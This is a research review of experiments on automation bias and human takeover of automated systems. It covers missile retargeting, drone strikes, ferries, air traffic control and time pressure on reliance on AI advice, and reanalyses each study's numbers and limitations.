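In the West Point study, the aid always gave a recommendation and the human always decided. Two experiments from the 2000s varied the degree of automation. Their software is now mostly of historical interest, but their tasks resemble commanding weapons more than looking at pictures of aircraft does.

Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, studied a new version of the US Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight. The Navy expected to launch up to 128 missiles in a single strike, so an operator choosing one for a newly discovered target would need help narrowing the list. Cummings and Guerlain were comfortable letting software rule out missiles that lacked the fuel or the right warhead. They were much more cautious about letting it recommend the best remaining missile, because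 the operator might have information that the algorithm lacked, such as that an intelligence agency expected another target to appear soon or that a missile's communications might be failing.

Cummings and Guerlain tested this with 64 engineering undergraduates, after excluding six who did badly on a qualifying quiz. The students trained for about an hour and a half, then completed two trials with printed mock-ups of the display. One version showed the data needed to choose a missile, and the other also marked suggested solutions with icons. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that more automation did not necessarily improve performance and that the aid could produce automation bias, so they kept automation to a minimum for retargeting decisions. The results do not give an error rate for naval operators, because the participants were students working on paper. The task, like the aircraft test,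 was also about accepting advice.

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, came closer to testing a takeover. Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones attacking a list of targets. Nine were US Air Force officers or belonged to an officer training programme. Each participant used one of four versions of the aid, so only three people used each version. Each did two half-hour sessions, one with seven changes of plan and one with 13.

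From time to time, headquarters removed a target from the list, with a red message and an audible alert. Mitchell and colleagues counted a serious error if the operator still allowed a drone to fire on that target. With the first three versions of the aid, a drone fired only if the operator gave the order. The fourth version armed and fired on its own unless the operator stopped it, and it gave up to 30 seconds' notice.

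| Degree of automation | What the aid did | Wrongful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Listed the schedule in a table | Most |
| Passive | Showed the schedule as a coloured timeline | Fewest, tied |
| Active | Also warned of busy periods and recommended delays | Fewest, tied |
| Super active | Showed the timeline and fired unless vetoed | More than the middle two |

Participants made only eight wrongful attacks, and the differences between versions were far from statistically significant (p = 0.878). With three people in each group, one careless participant could have changed the ranking of the versions. Workload had a clearer effect. Seven of the errors came in the busier sessions, where the 12 participants had nominally 36 chances to make one, and one came in the quieter sessions, which offered 24. The error rates were therefore about 19% and 4%, although the actual number of chances varied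 with how each session unfolded.

Operators in the manual group, which serves as a baseline, attacked cancelled targets even without a recommendation from an aid, so automation cannot be blamed for every wrongful attack in the other groups. The West Point study has no such baseline, because participants who received no advice could not revise their answer.

With the super active version, a wrongful attack meant that the operator had failed to take over, because the aid would act unless the operator stopped it. Mitchell and colleagues suspect that these operators had become complacent about firing and saw it as the aid's job. The operators correctly cancelled arming or firing 13 times, but they used the veto button for only five of these. For the other eight, they took the longer route of removing the target from the drone's plan. Mitchell and colleagues take this as evidence that the operators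 understood the situation and were not just clicking on whatever appeared. The super active group also had the highest overall performance in the busy sessions, so it is hard to rank the four versions by wrongful attacks alone.

The active version did worst overall in the busy sessions, even though it produced few wrongful attacks. It recommended postponing particular attacks to relieve busy periods. Each recommendation removed the conflict it addressed but sometimes created another. Operators became absorbed in asking for delays. The simulation gave a request made one minute before the deadline only about a 12% chance of approval, but some operators kept asking until the last moment while their other drones waited. Counting wrong recommendations would miss this harm, because each recommendation was defensible on its own.

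Mitchell and colleagues also found that, in an average half-hour session, drones spent more than four minutes waiting because the operator had not noticed that they needed attention. These delays made up 63% of all waiting time in the quieter sessions and 72% in the busier ones. They resemble the noticing stage of an unprompted takeover, although most came from ordinary tasks, such as telling a drone to fire, rather than from a failure of the aid.

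### Experienced naval users

Studies of experienced military users have not measured how often they follow a wrong recommendation. In *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays* (St John, Smallman and colleagues, 2005), 27 experienced US Navy users monitored a crowded airspace in a simulated air defence task and responded to serious threats. An algorithm continuously rated the threat from each aircraft and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones.

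The users spot-checked aircraft that the algorithm had dimmed, and the dimming had very little effect on which aircraft they judged to be threats. Their responses to threatening aircraft were still 25% more timely than with an ordinary display, and 25 of the 27 users preferred the new display. This suggests that experienced people can benefit from an aid without accepting all its judgments. However, this aid only directed users' attention and did not recommend a response, and dimmed aircraft stayed on the screen where users could check them.

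By then, the US Navy had been working on decision aids for tactical commanders for years. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes a prototype. But neither project gives a takeover time for an air defence crew whose aid has failed. The closest evidence is still the few vetoes missed by Mitchell and colleagues' three super active operators.

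### From the experiment to a command post

If a headquarters received 1,000 recommendations a day, 5% of them wrong, and its officers followed wrong advice as often as the cadets did (8.3% of the time), they would follow about four wrong recommendations a day. The confidence interval gives a range of two to six. A low rate can therefore still mean regular mistakes. The rate probably would not stay the same, so this is not a forecast.

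The rate could easily be higher than 8.3% in real use. The aid in the experiment was wrong half the time, and real aids are usually much more accurate. According to a systematic review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people make significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. The 8.3% also excludes the harder rounds, in which participants could not verify the answer. Officers in combat often have incomplete information, and in the full public survey people were slightly more likely to change their answer in the harder rounds. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues used a strike-planning task to study whether shorter deadlines also make people rely on an aid.

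The rate may also be lower in real operations, because an officer about to approve a strike has more reason to check a recommendation than a cadet who lost nothing by misidentifying an aircraft in the survey. Officers may also have radar tracks, radio calls and colleagues to consult. If two people checked each recommendation independently and each missed 8.3% of the errors, both would miss 0.7% of them. The true figure would be higher for two officers looking at the same faulty display, because their checks would not be independent.

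Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven system to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with 20 people instead of more than 2,000, which leaves far fewer people who might notice a mistake. Standing procedures can matter as much as individual judgment. Kahn and colleagues point out that an army could order its staff to trust an algorithm more than it deserves. A test of individual bias would not detect this problem, because the officers would be following orders.

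The cadets' 8.3% also leaves out omission errors, such as overlooking an approaching aircraft because the aid failed to flag it.

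## How often do ship and air traffic operators take over too late?

In an experiment with 32 people supervising simulated ferries, operators took control too late ten times, and each time another boat hit the ferry. In all ten cases they had 20 seconds to act, and nobody who had 60 seconds was late. Cheng and colleagues published these results for one collision scenario. The scenario appears to come from the ship experiment by Veitch and colleagues, since both papers describe 32 navigators and gamers and matching sets of five factors. Unlike the West Point aircraft test, which measured whether people accepted bad advice, this experiment measured whether they regained control in time.

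### A ferry that stops for the wrong boat

The simulated ferry was a copy of milliAmpere2, an 8.4-metre self-steering passenger ferry that the Norwegian University of Science and Technology developed to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. Participants supervised the simulated ferry from a control room ashore, with a map of the canal, a close-up of the traffic around each ferry and a main view for steering. They had a joystick and a panel for switching between automatic and manual control.

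The ferry's aid could avoid one boat but not two. When a first boat came within 40 metres, the ferry slowed to a stop to let it pass. Stopping put the ferry in the path of a second boat, which was approaching at about 5 knots and would hit the ferry unless the operator acted. This failure is hard to spot because stopping for a crossing boat looks like correct behaviour.

The researchers set the time window by choosing where the second boat started. At 5 knots, a boat covers about 50 metres in 20 seconds and 150 metres in 60. They timed each takeover from when the second boat left its berth to when the operator switched to manual, and counted it as late if the collision happened first.

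Four other factors varied. Half of the participants were licensed navigators and half regularly played video games. They watched the ferry run itself for either five or 30 minutes before the second boat appeared. Some supervised one ferry among fewer than ten boats, while others supervised three ferries among 15 boats, so the measured effect of extra ferries includes the effect of a busier canal. Some participants received a takeover request, while others had to notice the danger themselves. This is apparently the factor that Veitch and colleagues describe as a decision support system.

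### Which operators were late

Cheng and colleagues give the share of late takeovers in each condition but not the number of sessions. If each of the 32 participants faced the scenario once, the counts can be worked out, because only one set of whole numbers fits the published shares, the ten late takeovers, and the three further collisions that happened after a takeover.

| Time window | Ferries | Type of takeover | Share late | Sessions late (reconstructed) |
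|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | One | Requested | 0% | 0 of 2 |
| 20 seconds | One | Unprompted | 25% | 1 of 4 |
| 20 seconds | Three | Requested | 25% | 1 of 4 |
| 20 seconds | Three | Unprompted | 100% | 8 of 8 |
| 60 seconds | One or three | Either | 0% | 0 of 14 |

Eight of the ten late takeovers came from operators who supervised three ferries and had 20 seconds to take over, with no request from the system to do so. None of them took over in time. Operators with three ferries had to switch the main view between them, so the second boat could set off while they were looking elsewhere. When the system requested a takeover, three out of four operators took over in time. If the request made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance only about 2% of the time.

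The other cells are too small to support firm conclusions. One late takeover out of four gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 81% for the true rate. Even with 14 successes out of 14 with a 60-second window, the true failure rate could be as high as 19%.

The three-ferry condition deserves the most attention because it is closest to the remote centres Christensen and colleagues expect, where each operator is responsible for several vessels.

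The experiment was also easier than real work because participants were told to keep watching the screens, and the researchers made sure they could see and hear the takeover request. The results therefore leave out operators who had turned to other work or failed to notice an alarm.

### In time, but still too close

In three sessions, the operator took over before the deadline but still had a collision, which brings the total to 13 collisions in 32 sessions. At least one of these three operators had a 60-second window, so some operators with that window hit the second boat even though none of them took over late.

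This is partly because the window, like the time budgets in driving research, ran until the moment of collision, so an operator who took over near its end had almost no time to steer clear. Two of the three operators also told interviewers that they had no strategy for avoiding the boats. They said this afterwards, though, and a collision may lead operators to discount a plan they did have.

Cheng and colleagues also measured how far away the other boats were when the operator took control. They set the minimum safe distance at the combined length of the two boats, here 15.4 metres, and called a takeover adequate if it came in time and both other boats were farther away than that. Using a statistical model, they estimated that 69% of takeovers were adequate when operators had 60 seconds and 20% when they had 20 seconds. This is a harsh test because the ferry had already stopped to let the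 first boat pass, so that boat might well have been close through no fault of the operator.

All 14 operators with a 60-second window took control in time, but ten of them then failed to keep a safe distance while steering manually, passing within 15.4 metres of at least one boat.

### Navigators, gamers and boredom

Licensed navigators did not take over any faster than people who played video games. The test for a difference in takeover time gave a p-value of 0.99, which is almost no sign of a difference, and Veitch and colleagues report that neither group excelled. With 16 people in each group, the study could still have missed a moderate difference. The task also gave navigators little chance to use what they know, because spotting a second boat on a screen and moving a small ferry out of its way depends more on attention than on seamanship. The groups might well differ when handling a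 large ship in a tidal channel.

Veitch and colleagues found that longer monitoring made participants more bored but had only minor effects on their performance. Cheng and colleagues found no clear effect of longer monitoring on takeover time (p = 0.16). Among the operators who took over in time, those who had been watching for 30 minutes kept clear of both boats more often (5 of 12) than those who had been watching for five minutes (2 of 10). Boredom should have the opposite effect, but with so few operators the result could easily reverse in another experiment. Half an hour is also a short watch, so the experiment cannot show what happens in the sixth hour of a quiet night shift.

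The length of the window had by far the strongest statistical effect on takeover time (p < 0.0001), but the two groups' times would differ even if the operators were equally alert. Someone with 60 seconds can take over successfully after 40, by which time someone with 20 seconds has already had a collision. The shares of late takeovers are better evidence that the longer window helped. The researchers chose both windows after trying them out on volunteers, and these lengths suit small boats in a canal.

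### Conflicts that air traffic automation missed

Return-to-manual performance is how quickly and well an operator does a task by hand after the automation fails at it. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) measured it in 204 undergraduates, not controllers, using a simulated air traffic control task. Each participant first practised judging whether two aircraft would conflict or pass safely, using 560 pairs, then controlled traffic for half an hour without automation.

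In the main experiment, each student managed an air traffic sector for three half-hour sessions, usually with about eight aircraft at once. The students accepted aircraft into the sector, handed them off at the other side and had to prevent conflicts. Two aircraft were in conflict if they would come within 5 nautical miles of each other horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically.

Half of the students had automation that resolved conflicts by itself. As soon as a student accepted the second aircraft of a conflicting pair, the automation sent one of the two up 1,000 feet and logged the change. The other half had a lower degree of automation, which coloured every pair of aircraft flying at the same altitude on converging paths. Some of those pairs would pass safely, so the student had to decide which were in conflict and then act.

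Both versions missed the same six of the 30 conflicts and gave no sign of it. An alarm sounded only once the aircraft were already too close, so every successful takeover was unprompted.

Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer than the other group to resolve conflicts the automation had missed, counting only the conflicts that were resolved. In that time, an airliner flying at 510 knots, the speed on one of the simulation's aircraft labels, covers 1.7 nautical miles, or about a third of the minimum separation. The two groups did not differ reliably in the share of missed conflicts they resolved (p = 0.14).

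Practice during the task probably explains some of the delay. Students with the lower degree of automation had to judge and resolve the other 24 conflicts themselves, so they compared pairs of aircraft throughout. Those with the higher degree had only the six failures to resolve, and they also trusted their automation considerably more. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. More automation improves routine performance and reduces workload, but people become less aware of the situation and worse at taking over when the automation fails.

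Griffiths and colleagues found only part of that pattern. Students with the higher degree of automation took over more slowly, but their workload was not clearly lower (p = 0.08) and they were just as tired. The experiment did not measure situation awareness, so it cannot confirm that a loss of awareness caused the delay.

Some of the speed advantage may instead reflect a greater willingness to intervene. Students with the lower degree of automation more often tried to separate aircraft that would have missed each other anyway. The automation had coloured those pairs, which could have prompted some of the mistakes. In the simulation, a sound marked the error and the aircraft stayed where they were, but a real controller who did this would be taking over unnecessarily. A person who acts on weaker evidence will catch real conflicts faster but also raise more false alarms, and the time difference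 alone is not enough to distinguish this from better monitoring.

The delay could well be longer in a real control centre, because the automation in the experiment failed about every 15 minutes, which gave students good reason to keep checking it. But real controllers have years of practice at spotting conflicts, and many have colleagues beside them.

### Do workload, fatigue and trust predict a missed conflict?

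The same student could respond quickly to one missed conflict and slowly to the next. Such differences within individuals accounted for 85% of the variation in response times and 63% of the variation in whether students resolved a conflict at all, so choosing better operators could remove only part of the problem. Some of the variation within individuals must come from the conflicts themselves, since some were presumably easier to see, but an operator's condition also changes over a session.

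To measure those changes, Griffiths and colleagues paused the simulation every three minutes and asked students to rate their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement from 1 to 10. They compared the average of the last two ratings before each failure with the student's usual rating. The later of the two came about three minutes before the failure, so the conflict a student was about to miss could not have influenced it.

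When a student's workload was one point above their usual level, the odds that they would resolve a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. A student who normally resolved 80% of missed conflicts would then resolve about 70%. An extra point of fatigue reduced the odds by a factor of 1.40. Students who were more tired on average also did slightly worse.

Each extra point of trust raised the odds of resolving a missed conflict by a factor of 1.36, whereas research on automation bias might suggest that trust would lower them. Griffiths and colleagues think that students may have trusted the automation more as they learned to predict what it would do, including when it would fail.

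None of the four ratings predicted response times when the researchers analysed both groups together. When they analysed the groups separately, students with the lower degree of automation took 5.8 seconds longer to respond for each extra point of workload. With the higher degree, students who were more engaged than average responded 3.4 seconds faster for each extra point of engagement.

These results are not stable enough for a control room to use as a warning signal. The same research group had earlier tested 102 students with the same higher-degree automation. In that experiment, rising trust made people slower, by almost ten seconds per point among those who already trusted the automation most. Fatigue made some students faster, and workload made no difference. The 2025 experiment reproduced none of these findings, although its students were about as good at taking over as the earlier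 group. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that higher workload and fatigue in the newer sample may explain some of the change.

Chance may explain some of it too. The combined analysis tested 24 effects, relating four ratings to two measures of performance between people, within people and in combination. About one of the 24 would look significant by chance alone. Four were significant, all for whether students resolved the conflict, so chance is unlikely to explain them all. The link with workload is the most believable because it appeared with both degrees of automation in 2025.

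### Sensor failures during mooring

*Risk-Aware Fault-Tolerant Multisensor Fusion for Human–Machine Decision Support in Autonomous Navigation* (Kondratyev, Khekert and colleagues, 2026) reports a small set of trials in which control passed to operators during runs on a real vessel in confined waters, rather than in a simulator. The researchers made 40 runs over five days. Each run covered one phase of an arrival, and the phases ranged from transit through a restricted channel to securing the mooring lines. In 16 of the runs, the researchers deliberately degraded one or more sensors.

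The system combined 24 channels of data and shifted authority towards the operator when it could no longer guarantee the accuracy of its position estimate. Near a quay, a faulty sensor can make a vessel appear to have more room than it does. On average, the system detected a fault after 3.17 seconds and completed a controlled recovery after 6.34 seconds. During one docking with several simultaneous faults, it aborted at five consecutive checks. The researchers recorded no case in which it kept control when it should have given it up.

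The trials tested the equipment rather than human behaviour. Kondratyev and colleagues used the operator records only to check transfers of authority, response timing and the actions taken, and their protocol excluded workload, trust and general operator behaviour. The researchers staged every fault and the system detected every one, so operators never had to notice a failure that the system had missed. Response times from these trials therefore cover only the part of a takeover after detection, and exclude the 3.17 seconds the system took to detect a fault.

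The trials did not study the operators, and 16 staged events would be too few to establish a low failure rate anyway. Even if all 16 takeovers had been in time, the true rate of late takeovers could still be as high as 17%. The weather would also complicate any comparison, because all the runs with faults took place in bad conditions and the others in calm or moderate conditions.

### Trains

The remote operation of trains raises many of the same concerns. In *Human Factor Issues in Remote Ship Operations*, Kari and Steinert (2021) reviewed research on trains, ships, aerial vehicles, cranes, cars and mining, and sorted the human factors problems into 13 groups. The list is useful for designing a control room, but it cannot show how often rail operators intervene too late.

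The ferry results cannot fill the gap either, because a train cannot steer around an obstacle. A remote driver's main option is to brake, and a heavy train at speed needs a long distance to stop. The driver may decide what to do more quickly than a ferry operator, but the time to act can run out while the obstacle is still far away. A traffic controller who supervises automatic route-setting has a different task again, because the danger is a conflict between trains that may be several minutes apart.

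### Why there is no average rate

| Task | Participants | Time window | Type of takeover | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a ferry away from a second boat (Cheng and colleagues) | 32 navigators and gamers | 20 seconds | Unprompted | 9 of 12 late |
| Same | Same | 20 seconds | Requested | 1 of 6 late |
| Same | Same | 60 seconds | Either | 0 of 14 late, but at least one collision |
| Resolving aircraft conflicts that automation missed (Griffiths and colleagues) | 204 students | Until the aircraft were too close | Unprompted | 12.1 seconds slower with more automation, no clear difference in the share resolved |
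| Mooring with degraded sensors (Kondratyev and colleagues) | Operators on a test vessel | Varied by phase | Requested | System detected all faults, no study of operator behaviour |

Only the ferry experiment reports the share of takeovers that were late in each condition. The main air traffic result is a difference in seconds between two groups, which does not show what share of the missed conflicts students resolved. Wróbel and colleagues collected captains' recollections, but the average times do not show how many captains reached the bridge too late.

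Even within the ferry experiment, the overall rate depends on how the researchers divided the sessions among conditions. Operators with a 20-second window were late in ten of 18 sessions, or 56%. Almost half of those sessions were in the hardest condition, so weighting the four 20-second conditions equally lowers the rate to 38%. Cheng and colleagues' model gives a 31% failure rate with three ferries, but that figure averages conditions in which 100%, 25% and none of the operators were late.

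To estimate how often its own operators would take over too late, a shipping company would need to know how often hazards leave them 20 seconds and how often 60. Operators who supervised three ferries without takeover requests, and performed exactly as the participants did, would be late for 10% of hazards if one in ten left only 20 seconds, and for 50% if half did. The company can't get that proportion from the experiment, because the researchers chose how often each window occurred.

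## Does time pressure make people rely more on the aid?

Time pressure has made people rely more on a decision aid in some experiments and less in others. Researchers often expect hurried operators to defer to the aid. Boussemart and colleagues expected this of people planning missile strikes, and Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, expected it of cadets and officers deciding whether to attack from a drone.

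It is reasonable to expect people to rely more on the aid under time pressure, because accepting advice is usually quicker than checking it. A recommendation can also act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust by thinking, and people in a hurry stop adjusting sooner (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024, *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*). But according to research cited by Boussemart and colleagues, people under pressure also tend to stick to one way of working, even a poor one. An operator who has been working by hand may therefore continue without the aid.

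The experiments on this question measure how people use or follow advice. Unlike the ferry experiment, they don't measure whether people regain control in time.

### Agreement, accepted errors and joint performance

"Reliance" can mean several things in this research. People agree more with an aid if their final decisions match its advice more often. They accept more errors if they follow a larger share of its wrong advice. Joint performance gets worse if the person and the aid together make fewer good decisions. An experiment may find any one of these changes without the others.

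In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), participants assessed tissue samples with AI advice. Their average alignment with that advice, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it. These averages do not show whether the extra agreement was with good or bad advice.

Suppose that an aid chooses between two options and is right with probability *r*. People follow its advice with probability *a* when it is right and *b* when it is wrong. Then

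*agreement = ra + (1 − r)b*

*joint accuracy = ra + (1 − r)(1 − b)*

If time pressure adds ten percentage points to both *a* and *b*, agreement rises by ten points and joint accuracy changes by 10 × (2*r* − 1) points. With an aid that is right 95% of the time, joint accuracy rises by nine points, but the team also follows more of the aid's wrong recommendations. This increases total harm if following a wrong recommendation does more than 19 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which could easily be true of a missile strike.

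Time pressure also harms people's judgment when they work alone. If performance falls under a deadline when people work with an aid, that is therefore weak evidence that they relied too much on it, unless the performance of a comparison group without the aid declined less under the same deadline.

### Faces, puzzles and a chatbot

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether both pictures showed the same person. After the faces disappeared, participants gave a first answer, saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system, and gave a final answer, taking as long as they liked. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

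Participants changed their answer in 17.7% of trials after a two-second look and in 14.8% after a ten-second look. The system's help also improved their accuracy more after the shorter look. Hua and colleagues call this greater reliance but point out that hurried participants had more opportunity to change because their first answers were worse.

A rough calculation suggests that nearly all of the increase came from participants disagreeing with the system more often after the shorter look, rather than from being more willing to give way to it. The published averages imply that first answers were wrong about 37% of the time after two seconds and 32% after ten. Since the system was nearly always right, participants disagreed with it in roughly the same share of trials. They then changed their answer in about 48% of disagreements after the short look and 46% after the long one.

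The system gave wrong answers on only two pairs at each viewing time. These answers reduced participants' accuracy on those pairs by 44% after two seconds, 45% after five and 31% after ten. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.29), but with so few errors the experiment could easily have missed a real increase in reliance under time pressure. Shorter viewing made people less accurate on those pairs, averaged over their first and final answers. A hurried border officer would therefore probably fail to correct more of the system's mistakes, even without deferring to it more.

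Participants seem to have gone by their own certainty more than by the quality of the advice. When they described their first answer as a guess, they switched to the system's answer in 30% of trials if it was right and 33% if it was wrong. When they were "definitely" sure, they switched in 6.7% of trials in both cases. Even with help, participants averaged less than 80% at every viewing time, so they would have scored better by accepting everything the system said, including its errors.

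Swaroop and colleagues found a clearer increase in accepted errors. Their participants prescribed medicines to imaginary sick aliens by working through written rules. An aid recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a valid but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. The researchers measured overreliance as how often participants gave the same answer as the aid when its advice was wrong or inferior. Some participants saw on-screen timers with a recommended time of 60 seconds per puzzle, but nothing happened if they took longer.

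In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute shifts with and without timers. When the recommendation appeared together with the puzzle, overreliance was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13). People who had worked with timers kept up the pace after the timers disappeared, which made the two conditions harder to compare. An operator may likewise keep up the pace after a busy period ends.

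Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 316 people, each of whom worked for 20 minutes either with or without timers. This time overreliance rose from 41% to 59% with timers, but only from 36% to 44% among participants who had to give their own answer before seeing the recommendation.

Time pressure hardly reduced the joint performance of people and the aid. Participants who saw the recommendation with the puzzle scored 77% without timers and 74% with them, while the scores of people working without any aid fell from 66% to 51%. One reason is that an inferior medicine still earned half a point, so participants lost fewer points by following advice to choose one than by following wrong advice.

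Scores per puzzle also don't account for how much faster the hurried participants worked, averaging 41 seconds per puzzle instead of 76. At those speeds, a person would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes instead of 16, and follow about seven poor recommendations instead of three. More than half of that increase in poor recommendations followed comes from the faster pace, and the rest from the higher rate of overreliance.

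Research on reasoning with a chatbot produced the result that least fits the common expectation. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In their second study, 485 people worked on problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions tend to suggest a wrong answer at first glance. Participants could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some problems correctly and others incorrectly. One group of 228 had a 30-second countdown for each problem, and the other 257 had unlimited time.

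| | Unlimited time | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Problems on which people used the chatbot | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Right advice followed, when they used it | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Wrong advice followed, when they used it | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Accuracy with the chatbot available | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| Accuracy on one problem without it | 46.9% | 32.6% |

The hurried group did not rely more on the chatbot. They used it slightly less often, followed its wrong advice about as often, and followed its right advice less often. The deadline's effect on following right advice did not differ reliably from its effect on following wrong advice (p = 0.10), so the result does not show that hurry made people worse at telling good advice from bad. Shaw and Nave counted a timeout as a wrong answer, so some of the drop in following right advice may come from people who read the right answer but did not enter it in time.

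Even without a deadline, people followed three-quarters of the wrong advice they had asked for. Those who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its advice, and the deadline did not noticeably change that relationship.

Shaw and Nave also conclude that an accurate AI reduces the effect of time pressure. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, the deadline reduced accuracy by about nine percentage points on problems where the chatbot was right, compared with about 17 points among those who used it once or never. But participants chose how much to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Across all participants, the deadline reduced accuracy by 13 points with the chatbot available and 14 points without it, so access to a chatbot that was often wrong gave almost no protection on average.

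### Time before the advice and time after it

These results conflict less if we consider when people are short of time. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) gave people spatial reasoning and counting tasks. Participants answered alone, then saw an AI's suggestion and gave a final answer. The researchers separately limited the time for the first answer and the time for weighing the suggestion.

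Participants were less likely to follow the AI when they had less time to weigh its suggestion. People tended to keep their first answer. To change it, they have to understand the suggestion, compare it with their own reasoning and decide which is wrong. If time runs out before they finish, they still have their first answer.

Too little time before the advice can instead make people rely on it more, because they may have a poor answer or none at all when it arrives. When Hua and colleagues shortened only the time for looking, participants changed more answers. But Cao and colleagues found that the effect of a shorter look depended on the task, so this half of the explanation is less certain.

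Most experiments use a single deadline that covers both periods. Swaroop and colleagues' participants accepted more bad advice when it came with the puzzle, because they had no answer of their own to fall back on. Shaw and Nave's participants had to read the problem, type a question and read the reply within the same 30 seconds. Consulting a chatbot is slow, so a person in a hurry may reasonably skip it.

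One possible explanation for these results is that time pressure favours whatever answer is already in place when time runs out. That could be the operator's own first judgment or a recommendation shown from the start. Under a veto arrangement, it would be the aid's action. If this is right, a short deadline is more dangerous with a veto than with an aid that waits for approval. None of these experiments tested a veto, so this is only a prediction.

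The order of events does not explain everything. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) had 45 novices look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags, with five or ten seconds per bag. In half of the trials, an aid displayed its result before the image appeared. The shorter deadline reduced accuracy from 90.4% to 83.7%, but Rieger and colleagues found no evidence that it made participants rely more on the aid.

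Participants uncovered the image piece by piece with a mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of it they searched, an unusually direct measure of how carefully they checked. When a bag contained no weapon, people searched less of it if they were hurried, and also if they had the aid. The aid's effect was not detectably larger when people were hurried, although it should have been if they were using the aid as a substitute for looking.

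Participants had little reason to rely on the aid. It was right 85% of the time, while they were right 88.3% of the time without it and 86.3% with it. Rieger and colleagues note that earlier experiments with much tighter deadlines and highly reliable aids did find more reliance under pressure. Time pressure may make people rely more on an aid only if they believe it is better than they are, or if they have no time to do anything else.

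The task's timeout rule may have mattered too. A bag counted as free of weapons if time ran out, and the shorter deadline mainly made people miss weapons, with a smaller effect on false alarms. Control rooms also have a rule for what happens if nobody answers, and operators' errors under pressure will probably tend toward the outcome that rule sets.

### Strike planning, unmanned vehicles and drone attacks

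In tasks that resemble command, time pressure has made people use an aid more often and catch fewer of its errors, but the two findings come from different experiments.

The evidence on use of the aid comes from Boussemart and colleagues, who had 16 people, mostly from MIT, match Tomahawk missiles to missions. Participants could build the plan by hand or press a button for an automated one. The automated plan always met the fixed requirements, such as the right warhead for the mission, but it usually wasn't the best available. In the calmer session, participants had five minutes. In the other, new orders reversed the missions' priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to redo the plan.

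The odds of people using the automation were twice as high in the hurried session (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.4). Someone who would otherwise have used it half the time would therefore use it two times in three. Neither overall performance nor the order of steps people followed to build their plans changed detectably. The automation may have made up for the lost time, or the pressure may have been too mild to do harm.

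The new orders not only shortened the time but also made the existing plan wrong, so participants had a reason to ask for another one however long they had left. Boussemart and colleagues checked that the two sessions did not differ in the first three and a half minutes, which makes it unlikely that one scenario was harder than the other. But this check cannot separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of having to plan twice. A cleaner test would have reversed the priorities in both sessions and left five minutes in one of them.

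The interviews afterwards gave mixed evidence. Several participants said they should have used the automation when the orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. Some had refused to use it at all because they disliked relying on an unfamiliar algorithm and thought they could do better. The participant who produced the best plan in the hurried session considered the algorithm good enough, used it, and then improved its plan by reassigning a pair of missiles.

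For a strike planner under time pressure, using the aid too little may be as much of a problem as using it too much. The experiment cannot show whether hurried planners accept invalid plans, because the automation never produced one.

Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* did include advice that people should reject. Participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to choose an unmanned vehicle for each mission by accepting or rejecting an aid's recommendation. With 12 seconds, they used the aid less accurately and reported a higher workload. Accurate use means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, so joint performance fell.

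Salatino and colleagues, who summarise the experiment, report that participants also detected fewer of the aid's errors when they had 12 seconds. This is the most direct evidence that time pressure leads people to accept more errors in a command-like task, but it does not prove that they deferred to the aid. They may instead have run out of time to compare the vehicles and guessed. Guessing would also make people miss more errors, but they would reject more correct advice, whereas people who deferred would reject less. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, because a warning against trusting the aid too much would not help people who are guessing.

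A more transparent display improved accuracy, in line with *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), but did not remove the loss from time pressure. Tatasciore and Loft conclude that time pressure can affect how people process even highly transparent information. That makes sense, because operators have to read the explanation in the same 12 seconds. A navy cannot count on better explanations to make up for giving its operators less time to decide.

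The experiment by Salatino and colleagues had the most relevant participants, 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. They played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack a group of enemies, with 15 or 4 seconds for each decision. In half of the conditions, an AI gave a recommendation after they had reviewed the scenario. Some scenarios clearly justified an attack and others clearly ruled it out. In the morally difficult ones, an attack would endanger civilians or infrastructure, while holding fire could put allied troops at risk.

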